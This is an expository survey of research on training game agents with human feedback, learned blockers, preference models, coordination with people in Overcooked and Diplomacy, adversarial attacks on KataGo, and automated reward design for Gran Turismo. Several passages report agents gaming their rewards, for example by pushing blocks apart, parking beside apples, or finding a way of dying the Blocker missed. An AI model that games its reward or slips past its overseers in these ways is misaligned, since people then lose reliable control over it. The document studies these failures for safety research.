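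The researchers repeated the cycle for one kind of request, building towers. The imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time. After people had played with it and raters had judged the recordings, a retrained agent reached 57%. A second round with the improved agent raised this to 72%, compared with 61% for human players. This is good evidence that repeated feedback works, but it took a lot of data, with more than 50,000 new episodes in each round.

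The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. These agents did well on automated tests of the same tasks but poorly when people judged them on 162 scenarios from real play. This supports the argument that hand-written rewards miss much of what people want. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the hand-written rewards covered only six tasks, while the reward model had learned from whatever the setters asked for.

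### Blocking actions before they happen

All of those marks came after the event, so marking a collision as an error may prevent the next one, but somebody has already been hit. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between an agent and a game because they wanted the agent to learn without making even one serious mistake.

A person watches a slowed-down game and sees each action the agent proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The researchers record every decision and use the data to train a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's vetoes. The Blocker then takes over from the person, with the game running at full speed, and stays on permanently. It is a kind of shield, except that its definition of unsafe comes from people's decisions instead of a written rule.

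The researchers chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games and spent about four hours overseeing the agent in each.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | none |
| Road Runner | dying on the first level | deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

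Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one whose earlier training had rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone.

The experiment also tested whether a penalty alone would prevent catastrophes. Other agents had the same human oversight at first, but afterwards they received a large penalty for each catastrophe and nothing blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain in a whole game, yet the catastrophes never stopped completely. In Pong, an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone would partly forget this as training continued and try to enter the zone again. Turning off both learning and random variation in its actions reduced the attempts to zero. A studio that freezes its policy before release would avoid this forgetting in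 the released game, but people who test against an agent that is still learning would be exposed to it.

Road Runner was harder because there are many ways to die and dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level and score more. An early Blocker worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent found a way of dying that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Deaths then rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. So a learned blocker can also miss cases, and an agent that gains from a missed case is likely to find it.

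A person could prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment, but often can't prevent a high-speed crash that late. The overseers also took an average of 0.8 seconds to process each observation. GT Sophy makes eight decisions in that time, so a person could vet them all only if the race ran at an eighth of its normal speed. A studio could slow down a private training session, but not a race against a customer.

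### Judging imagined behaviour

People could also judge harmful behaviour that never took place. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that asks people about imagined behaviour before the agent acts. A network first learns from recordings how the game responds to actions. The software uses this learned simulator to invent four kinds of behaviour:

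- behaviour that several copies of the reward model score differently, so an answer will settle something
- behaviour that the model scores very highly, which exposes reward hacking
- behaviour that the model scores very badly, to check that it has the right idea of danger
- behaviour unlike anything people have already judged

A person labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, and a model learns from the labels. Once the person is satisfied with the model's scores, the agent uses the model to plan in the real game.

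In a simple navigation task, the resulting model recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered one. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately placed the trap where those agents would rarely encounter it in training, and a program simulated all the human answers.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the method with real people. Their agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena safely, and their recordings were used to train the simulator. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching clips generated by the simulator and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

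The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary RL agent ate all three, but only after falling off more than 900 times in training. Overall, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all its training falls were contractors' mistakes. Removing the recordings of those mistakes made no significant difference to safety, so the agent could learn to avoid the edge without any example of a fall.

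In a second arena, the distance between two blocks controlled the ordinary RL agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent could do the task because its reward came from a model of people's judgements.

Even so, the researchers had to add a hand-written bonus for eating apples to the reward. Contractors drew higher curves as the agent approached an apple, so the best strategy under their judgements alone was to walk up to an apple and stand there.

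### Asking people for their reasons

When someone prefers one clip to another, their choice doesn't show why. The car in one clip may be faster, or the car in the other may have hit somebody. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask for the reason.

They tested the idea in a car-racing game seen from above. They first trained a world model, which is a learned simulator of the game, on 600 recorded episodes. A person then drove inside the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes badly on purpose to produce useful examples. This driving replaces ReQueST's slow search for informative behaviour. The person then answered 500 questions about pairs of clips from those drives, saying whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better.

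The answers become target probabilities for the reward model. When only one clip is safe, the model is trained to predict that people will choose it 100% of the time. When both are safe and the person prefers one, the target is 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, between the two clips' rewards, so training does not push the gap beyond that. No finite gap reaches 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips.

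The questions took about 66 minutes. The best ReQueST model in the same game needed about 102 minutes of labelling, plus 242 minutes of waiting while the computer generated clips. The agent trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and covered less of the track than the better of the two preference-only agents.

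A harder version added potholes and other cars, and when the person rejected a clip, they gave the most serious reason. The researchers could then change the target for each hazard. When they set a slightly lower target for grass than for potholes and cars, the agent stayed well clear of potholes and cars but drove on the grass more often. Lowering the target for collisions had the side effect that other cars knocked the agent into potholes.

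These trade-offs show that the reasons are still converted into a reward, which has the weaknesses of any reward. A designer still decides how much worse a crash is than a pothole, even though people decide which clips are unsafe. The other cars also followed a simple script. If people drove them, the simulator would have to simulate how a driver reacts when a car cuts in, and Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks.

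### What the judgements cost

| Task | Human work |
|---|---|
| One Atari game (Christiano and colleagues) | 5,500 comparisons, about 5 hours |
| Pong with a Blocker (Saunders and colleagues) | 4 hours of oversight |
| Eating apples in 3D (Rahtz and colleagues) | 160 hours exploring, 10 hours judging |
| Car racing with reasons (Kazantzidis and colleagues) | 600 recorded episodes, 5 minutes of play in the simulator, 66 minutes judging |
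| Open-ended requests in the Playhouse | 5.1 million marks on about 30,000 hours of recordings |

The cheap cases each taught one narrow task in a small game. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the cost of computing. The Playhouse agents had to handle almost anything a person might ask, and DeepMind says the project collected more than 25 years of interaction in total. A racing studio would probably fall between the two, because its agent does one job but meets many kinds of driver.

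Well-behaved agents are the most expensive to supervise. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that good would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may take 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, they estimate at least a year.

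ReQueST offers one way to collect more examples of bad behaviour, since software can generate as many hypothetical examples as people have time to judge. A studio could also ask testers to provoke the agent, which would make it behave badly more often than it would by chance.

The expense also recurs. The Playhouse researchers describe human feedback for RL as "expensive, dynamic, and *local*", meaning a reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to what people have already judged. If a studio retrains its agent and the agent drives differently, people have to judge it again.

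The work can be unpleasant too. Rahtz and colleagues describe their contractors' task as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness. Each curve took about 90 seconds to draw and covered less than a second of play.

### When raters disagree

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes however obvious the choice. On most of their Atari games, people's answers were about as useful as perfectly consistent ones or slightly less useful. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the contractors' answers were inconsistent with one another.

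Kazantzidis and colleagues measured disagreement by having a second person answer the same 600 questions. Both people skipped 172 of them, often because the simulator produced a garbled picture or the case was unclear. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of questions with an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest. An agent trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass.

Mistakes about safety matter far more than differences of taste. The agent still drove safely when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but not when more than 15% of the safety answers were wrong. The low disagreement about safety is encouraging, but driving on grass is much easier to identify than bullying. The two people also followed the same instructions, but still differed over cars that came close to the edge.

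Players also disagree about conduct itself, as they did about the ramming driver in Forza. A reward model trained on everyone's answers would blend their views. If 60% of people prefer a rough overtaking move to a gentle one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the rough move an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The result is the same whether everyone finds the choice close or 40% of players hate being shoved. Asking more people makes the 60% estimate more accurate but doesn't help the players who prefer the gentle move.

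The Playhouse data can't show much about which people object to which behaviour, because an average of only 1.2 raters judged each episode. A studio that wants to know this would have to show the same clips to many people and keep each person's answers separate.

### Harm that raters miss

The Playhouse raters were looking for success at the task. They had to mark clear mistakes and irrelevant actions, and the example closest to harm in their instructions was knocking over other objects. An agent that pushed past the setter to reach the duck could have received only progress marks. The 89% success rate is therefore little evidence of whether the agent was pleasant or safe to play with. A studio could fix this fairly easily by asking raters or players whether the agent treated anyone badly.

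Raters also watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint. In a racing game, that view would show the road ahead of the agent but not the car it had just forced onto the grass. A fairer procedure would include the other driver's view and ask that driver whether the move felt like racing or bullying.

A related problem is that replayed setters can't answer the agent's questions, as the Playhouse researchers acknowledge. They also can't object, move away or quit. If an agent learned to crowd people during training, the recorded person would carry on as if nothing had happened, and only the reward model could detect the problem.

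The team also tried replacing the recordings with agents trained to imitate setters. Solvers trained this way did as well in live sessions as those trained with recordings, but worse on difficult test scenarios. Unlike a recording, an imitation setter can respond to what the solver does, but it can only react to bad treatment the way people do if its training data include people being treated badly.

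Some harms build up too slowly for raters to see in a short clip. The Playhouse researchers warn that raters tend to mark immediate progress, which could make an agent short-sighted. A flattering companion could earn approval in every clip while its player gradually stopped seeing friends. Learning from human judgement assumes, as Rahtz and colleagues state, that people can recognise an unsafe situation or one that is heading that way. This assumption is reasonable for a car near a cliff but much less so for manipulation, which works best when the person judging it doesn't notice it.

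### Whose judgement counts

Test drivers helped choose GT Sophy's final policy. They made far fewer judgements than training a reward model would have required, but they could only choose among behaviours learned from the reward function Sony had written.

More recent work builds preferences into the reward itself. Muslimani and colleagues needed only 118 comparisons for their Gran Turismo agents, because the designers had already decided what to measure and the comparisons were needed only to weight each measure. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) also adjusts the weights of a written reward, but uses a language model instead of players.

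Capobianco and colleagues, whose coachable agents can change style after training, say the user should decide how much winning to give up for a particular style. This suits players with different tastes, but it doesn't help with behaviour that nobody thought to make adjustable.

A studio could combine these methods. Testers could identify bad conduct that the designers missed, the designers could turn the clearest kinds into limits or settings, and a reward model could cover the rest. Some players would then learn that the new agent backs off and start pushing it around, so judgements collected earlier would no longer describe the races people were having.

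## Is there a fixed way to play well with people?

A studio has to settle an agent's rules, reward function and limits before it ships a game. This works if the best way to play with people stays the same, so that what suited the testers also suits the customers. If players change how they play, partly in response to the agent, older judgements go out of date and continued human feedback makes more sense. Game theory helps to explain why assuming a fixed way to play well is riskier in some games than in others.

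### Games with an unbeatable strategy

Suppose a racing driver reaches the last corner in second place and can attack on the inside or the outside, while the leader can cover only one side. The attacker wins the race by picking the uncovered side and loses otherwise. An attacker who always goes inside will lose to any leader who has noticed the habit. An attacker who picks a side at random, with equal chances, wins half the time whatever the leader does. A leader who covers a side at random, also with equal chances, limits any attacker to that same rate.

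This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many options has a balance point like this one. Write *V(π, σ)* for the average result of a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ, where a strategy may involve chance. The minimax theorem is then:

$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma) \;=\; \min_\sigma \max_\pi V(\pi,\sigma)$$

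The left side is the highest payoff the player can guarantee against the toughest possible opponent. The right side is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold the player to. Because the two are equal, a player with the right strategy does no worse by committing to it in advance. If the players also take each role equally often, that strategy can't lose on average to anyone.

The guarantee holds however strangely the opponent plays. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two tiny games to show how competition differs from cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that earns it 3 points if the human replies well, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a move that would earn the pair 8 points if the human replied well, but they get 1 when the human blunders.

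Self-play also suits zero-sum games better than cooperative ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Each copy of a competitive agent earns reward by exploiting the other, so training keeps producing new challenges. But once two cooperating copies find a way of working together that succeeds, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, so they stop exploring.

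Playing with people seldom meets the theorem's conditions. A race may have eight cars, and when two crash, both lose. Enjoyment isn't zero-sum either, since the loser of a close race may have more fun than the winner of a dull one. Even where the theorem applies, it only describes an opponent that doesn't lose, which isn't what most players want.

### Two people meet in a corridor

Suppose an agent and a person walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to their own left or right. Each gets 1 point if they pass and nothing if they collide.

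| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When two people walk toward each other, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each picks a side at random with equal chances, and they bump into each other half the time.

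Zero-sum games can also have several equilibria, but players don't need to coordinate on one. All the equilibria have the same value, and a player who uses a strategy from one loses nothing against an opponent who uses a strategy from another. In the corridor, however, someone who has learned to keep left will collide with someone who has learned to keep right, although each is following a good convention.

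The agent's best choice therefore depends on the person. If the person keeps left with probability *p*, the agent passes with probability *p* by keeping left and 1 − *p* by keeping right, so it should keep left whenever *p* is above 1/2. An agent that always keeps left bumps into one person in ten in a building where 90% of people keep left, but nine in ten where 90% keep right.

An agent that chooses its side of a corridor by coin toss gets past half the time, whoever it meets, and no other strategy guarantees more. The coin toss guards against the worst possible partner. That makes sense against an opponent, but with an ordinary partner it gives up most of the benefit of coordinating.

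The agent could watch the person and react, which works well if the person commits to a side early enough. If both watch and react, they keep stepping into each other's way. For example, an agent that responds to each bump by switching to the side the person has just used will bump into a person with a fixed habit at most once. But if the person follows the same rule, both will switch at the same moment after every bump and never get past each other.

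### Why the target may move

Real players also learn. Someone who keeps meeting an agent that always goes left will start going left, and the agent's results will improve even though only the person has adapted. Players can also learn to exploit an agent, for example by steering at a racing agent that always backs away.

Norms also differ between groups. Drivers keep left in Japan and right in the United States, and neither rule is better. Gaming communities have their own conventions about contact between cars, which is partly why one Forza player loved a computer-controlled driver that others reported as a bully. If a policy has learned one group's habits, another group can find the same behaviour rude.

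People can keep inventing new tasks through language, like the open-ended requests in the Playhouse that *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. Because they make up the goals as they go along, nobody can work out the best strategy in advance.

### Cooking with strangers

Most experiments on this question use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, repeating this as many times as they can before time runs out. Both get the same reward for each delivery. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In one, called Coordination Ring, the cooks move around a loop. As in the corridor problem, either direction works if both cooks choose it, but they block each other if they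 go in opposite directions.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook with this network. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another within a small population of agents that learned together.

Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent that had practised with the imitation human scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. In some kitchens, teams of a person and this agent outscored pairs of people.

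The self-play agents tended to stick to one direction round the ring. If a person went the other way, they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen they used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with human data used both pots and usually let the person choose the route when it was carrying onions.

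People learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, for example by staying out of a corner the agent kept walking through. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the differences between agents were smaller with real people than with a simulated person who couldn't learn. A team's score therefore may not show that the human did most of the adapting.

### Varied training partners

Collecting human games is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to do without them in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, began with 32 agents trained separately by self-play, so that different agents would settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then froze all 96 and trained a new agent to cook with every one. Since the frozen partners could no longer learn,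 the new agent had to adapt to them.

In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and said after every second game which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with an imitation human. People also preferred the new agent to every alternative, although its lead over the agent trained with an imitation human was narrow (p = 0.047).

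Without the half-trained and untrained partners, average deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and scores with real people also dropped significantly. Increasing the number of training partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the simulated human from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8. This gives some hope that a limited variety of training partners can prepare an agent for most people, at least in a game this small.

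The players' comments were mostly about adapting. One noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got "stuck" until the person made way. The same player found it most efficient when a partner kept to one job, which left the other free. Another complained that some partners were too chaotic to adapt to. A partner can apparently be easy to work with because it is flexible or because it is predictable.

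Variety in training partners' skill and conventions doesn't help if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so all the self-play partners learn to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may reasonably cook with tomatoes anyway, and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play then spoils the soup because it is still trying to help make onion soup.

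Even when all the players are trying to make the same soup, no single convention suits everyone. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring. In situations where the choice of convention mattered, the convention found by ordinary self-play suited people's behaviour only half the time. An agent trained on several deliberately different conventions was the only agent to score significantly better than the average score with an expert human partner.

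### Results from 2025 and 2026

Random variety is an inefficient way to find an agent's weaknesses. An alternative is to train a second network to look for partners that the agent handles badly, but the minimax version, which rewards that network for making the team fail, works poorly. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) show that the network settled on useless partners, such as one who stood still in a corner, from whom the agent learns little.

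They had more success with regret, which compares how well a partner *P* does with a copy of itself and how well it does with the agent *C*:

$$\text{Regret} = V(P,P) - V(P,C)$$

Suppose a partner scores 100 with its own copy and 40 with the agent. Its regret is the difference, 60, so the agent has something to learn. The partner in the corner scores nothing with anyone, so its regret is zero. The search could choose only among partners that a frozen model had learned from cooperative games, which kept it from producing saboteurs.

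Forty people tested the resulting agent in two kitchens. In the more complex one, where cooks could choose between two recipes, it scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In the simpler one, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, possibly because both were close to the best achievable score.

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent trained only with itself, but in kitchens that software generated from about 10<sup>17</sup> possibilities, so it couldn't rely on a memorised route. Carroll's team had suggested in 2019 that varying the kitchens might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of coordinating.

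Eighty people played with the new agent and several rivals, 40 in each of two kitchens that the new agent had never seen. It outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had trained in those kitchens, but scored lower than E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict its moves. Yet people rated the new agent the most enjoyable, least frustrating and most adaptable partner, and it collided with them least often. The researchers saw it move out of people's way even when doing so lowered the score, and suggest that it had learned this as a general norm.

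A studio that ranked these agents by score would have shipped one that people liked less. The number of collisions is arguably the more useful result for preventing harm. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counts human-agent collisions per delivery, in a study with 40 people, and reports that its method reduced physical conflicts and raised scores.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens and saved versions from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with all the saved versions, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the game would look like a moment later. Because that depends partly on the partner's next move, this task encouraged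 the network to keep track of the partner.

Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens it had never seen. It had the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The comparison left out E3T and Chaudhary's agent, so it doesn't show which method is best overall. The work by Chaudhary, Jha and Zhang comes from overlapping teams at the University of Washington, so a repeat by another group would add more than a fourth study from these teams.

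Overcooked may be too easy. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for testing coordination with strangers, and offers a version with several ingredients, changing recipes and a limited view. Carroll's team had raised a related doubt about their own result. They suggested that an erratic practice partner might help just by leading the agent into more situations, whether or not the partner resembles a human, though they thought this unlikely. If that were true, the gains in Overcooked would show that agents can learn to handle unfamiliar situations, but much less about whether they can understand people.

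### Diplomacy and Go

The board game Diplomacy offers a test of the theory because it has both a two-player, zero-sum version and a full seven-player version in which players need allies to win. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents without any human game data, in versions where players can't exchange messages. Their agent became superhuman in the two-player game. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced an agent that had found a different equilibrium from agents that started from human play, and its style was incompatible with theirs.

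The team's next agent, Diplodocus, stayed close to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A network first learns τ, the probability that a person would make each move. The agent then looks for a policy with a high expected value *Q*, less a penalty for departing from τ. For a single decision, the solution is:

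$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

If two moves look equally good, the agent picks each as often as people do, so in the corridor problem it would follow the local habit. In a made-up example, people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and the less popular move is worth 1 point more. The agent plays the better move 40% of the time with λ at 1 and 93% of the time with λ at 0.25.

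In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the ratings. Playing like a human helped them, because an agent with unfamiliar habits makes a poor ally. But the result also supports the case for a fixed policy, because Diplodocus did no further training during the tournament and the habits it had learned from old games still suited people it had never met.

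Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unbeatable strategy exists. Programs trained by self-play have been far stronger than any human for years, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that they have not found that strategy, even approximately. The team trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

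The adversary let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save its stones. People could learn this strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help during play. The researchers later tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

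The minimax theorem guarantees that an unbeatable strategy exists, but self-play may fail to find it. This matters for a studio that freezes a policy before release. Its testers may never think of the equivalent of the surrounded ring, but millions of customers have years to look for it, and whoever finds it can post a video of it. A racing agent might have a similar weakness that lets people push it off the road or makes it swerve into a bystander. The studio would then have to change the agent, however well it was originally trained.

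### The case for a fixed policy

A policy can be worth shipping even if it isn't perfect with everyone. The best evidence that a few fixed principles can help a lot comes from *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They built a real-time game much like the corridor, in which a pedestrian and a car, each controlled by one player, try to cross the same spot. Players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, both scores drop to zero, and then the driver loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150. A round lasts about six seconds.

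From 3,456 encounters between 96 people, the researchers identified three things that set smooth crossings apart:

- It became clear early on who would go first.
- One player claimed priority while the other yielded, so that they neither both raced nor both held back.
- The player with the better position or speed usually went first.

They wrote these principles into instructions for a language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small, fast policy to copy its decisions. Teams of a person and this policy scored 43% more in total than pairs of people, and the human partners' own scores were higher than with any other agent tested.

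The principle about advantage addresses the corridor shuffle. Without it, two copies of the same agent did poorly together because they reasoned alike and neither had a reason to yield. A difference in position or speed lets them settle who goes first without agreeing beforehand.

Part of the improvement came from caution. A version of the agent whose instructions simply put avoiding collisions first came within about 12% of the same total, so it also outscored pairs of people by roughly 28%. The experiment couldn't show whether people would learn to exploit the agent, because Yang and colleagues rotated partners and hid their identities to keep players from learning about one another. The researchers also found no significant effect of age or gender on scores, which suggests the principles aren't peculiar to one age group or sex. They didn't compare countries or gaming communities.

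There is a further argument for a fixed policy, which is that adapting to people doesn't require any change to the program. A policy can take the whole history of a game as its input:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_0, o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_0$ to $o_t$ are the agent's observations so far and $a_t$ is its next action. The network's weights stay the same, but the agent behaves differently with different partners.

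A simple rule of this kind, which a designer could write in two lines, can work well in the corridor. The agent keeps its side after a successful pass and tosses a coin after a bump to decide whether to switch. Whatever the person does next, the two have an even chance of passing. After a first bump, they therefore bump once more on average before they pass, and from then on they pass every time if the person also sticks with what worked. The rule works with stubborn people, people who always switch, and copies of itself.

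Trained agents can similarly adapt to a partner's skill. In one situation Zhang and colleagues examined, their agent was holding an onion and could put it in either of two pots. It used the nearer pot, which was more efficient, when its partner was well trained, but preferred the pot that needed only one more onion when its partner was poorly trained, so that the team would finish at least one soup. The researchers could also estimate a human partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the estimate loosely matched people's own account of their experience.

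Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) took this further in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, with a coach for drone racing. The coach blends an expert's commands with the learner's and decides from moment to moment how much to help. It trained on simulated learners who improved at different rates. A single trained policy then adapts to real people by estimating their skill from how they fly and updating the estimate as they improve. In a study with 33 people, learners who had this coach cut their lap times by 27.9% on average after 40 minutes of training, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

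A fixed program may still play well with people who differ and learn, as long as it does not treat them all alike. But it can adapt only in ways that its training prepared it for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent depends on the variety of its training partners and tracks a person's general skill better than their particular intentions. GT Sophy had a similar gap, colliding with people who braked early before it practised against a wider range of opponents.

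An agent also can't learn everything about a person from how they play. It can learn within a lap that a driver brakes early, but it may not be able to tell from their steering whether they enjoyed being bumped. If players' views about acceptable contact shift over a few years, a frozen agent will keep applying the old standard, however skilfully it plays, until someone notices the shift and changes the standard.

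Some standards are much more stable than others. In a cooking game, hardly anyone wants a partner who keeps walking into them, whatever the kitchen layout or the player's country, so a studio can reasonably build collision avoidance into an agent permanently. How hard an agent should fight for a corner in a race, or when it should give way to someone who is pushing, depends far more on who is playing and what they have learned about the agent.

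### An experiment that would decide

None of the Overcooked studies could settle this, because their players didn't spend long enough with the agents. In the experiments by Strouse's and Jha's teams, sessions lasted about half an hour, which players split among several partners. That is long enough to see whether an agent plays well with strangers, but far too short for players to develop tricks, teach them to one another and change what counts as normal play.

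A better experiment would run for several months in a game that people already play, and would assign players at random to one of three agents:

- a frozen agent that treats everyone alike
- a frozen agent that adapts to each player from the history of their games
- an agent that the studio retrains every few weeks on players' judgements

The players should include beginners, experts and people from communities with different conventions, and they should be free to share tricks. The researchers would track collisions, scores and players' ratings, and report results for the worst-treated tenth separately, since an average can hide how badly those players fared.

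If the adaptive frozen agent did as well as the retrained one in the last month, including with people who were trying to exploit it, a fixed program would be good enough for that game. If it started out equal and fell steadily behind, what counts as playing well would be changing faster than the agent could adapt. New players should also try the final version of each agent. If the frozen agent still suited newcomers but not veterans, the veterans would probably have learned to exploit it. If it suited neither group, the community's standards would probably have shifted.

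Studios will want a cheaper substitute for testing with people, usually cross-play, in which researchers pair agents that trained separately and measure how well they cooperate. Nobody knows how reliably this predicts results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a study designed to find out. The game is a moon landing in which one partner controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The researchers train agents with simulated partners that have human-like reaction delays, averaging 140 to 190 milliseconds, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. They plan to rank the agents by cross-play and then by how well they land with people. If the two rankings disagree, studios will need human players for even the early rounds of testing.

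## Can software take over the human judging?

People made more than five million marks to train the Playhouse agent, and a studio that retrains an agent needs new judgements. If a model could judge conduct as people do, most of that work would disappear. A designer could also describe the opponent they want in a sentence instead of guessing at penalties. Software would write a reward from the sentence, train an agent on it, and revise the reward based on how the agent played.

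Sony AI has built a system like this for Gran Turismo 7. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma and colleagues instructed it to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared the resulting agents with GT Sophy, an agent trained on a reward that experts had tuned by hand.

### From a sentence to a racing agent

The system works in rounds. In each round, the language model GPT-4o writes ten candidate rewards. It receives the instruction and an annotated list of the data the game provides, but none of the game's code. It describes the parts of each reward in plain English, turns them into code and gives each part a weight. If the code crashes, the system returns it to the model with the error message.

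Training an agent on every candidate would be expensive, so a filter discards five of the ten. The filter relies on pairs of recorded drives from earlier rounds and on a model's verdict about which drive in each pair was better. It calculates the average reward that a candidate would have given each drive. Suppose the verdict favoured a clean drive over one with a crash. A candidate with too small a collision penalty might give the clean drive 4.1 points and the other 4.6, which counts as a disagreement. The candidate's overall score is

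$$\sigma = \frac{2P - |D|}{|D|}$$

where |*D*| is the number of past comparisons and *P* is the number on which the candidate agrees with the verdict. If it agrees on eight out of ten, σ is (16 − 10)/10 = 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, and guessing gives about 0. The measure comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), where it helped people choose between reward functions.

The system then trains an agent on each of the five remaining rewards for about a fifth as long as a full GT Sophy run, which takes around ten days.

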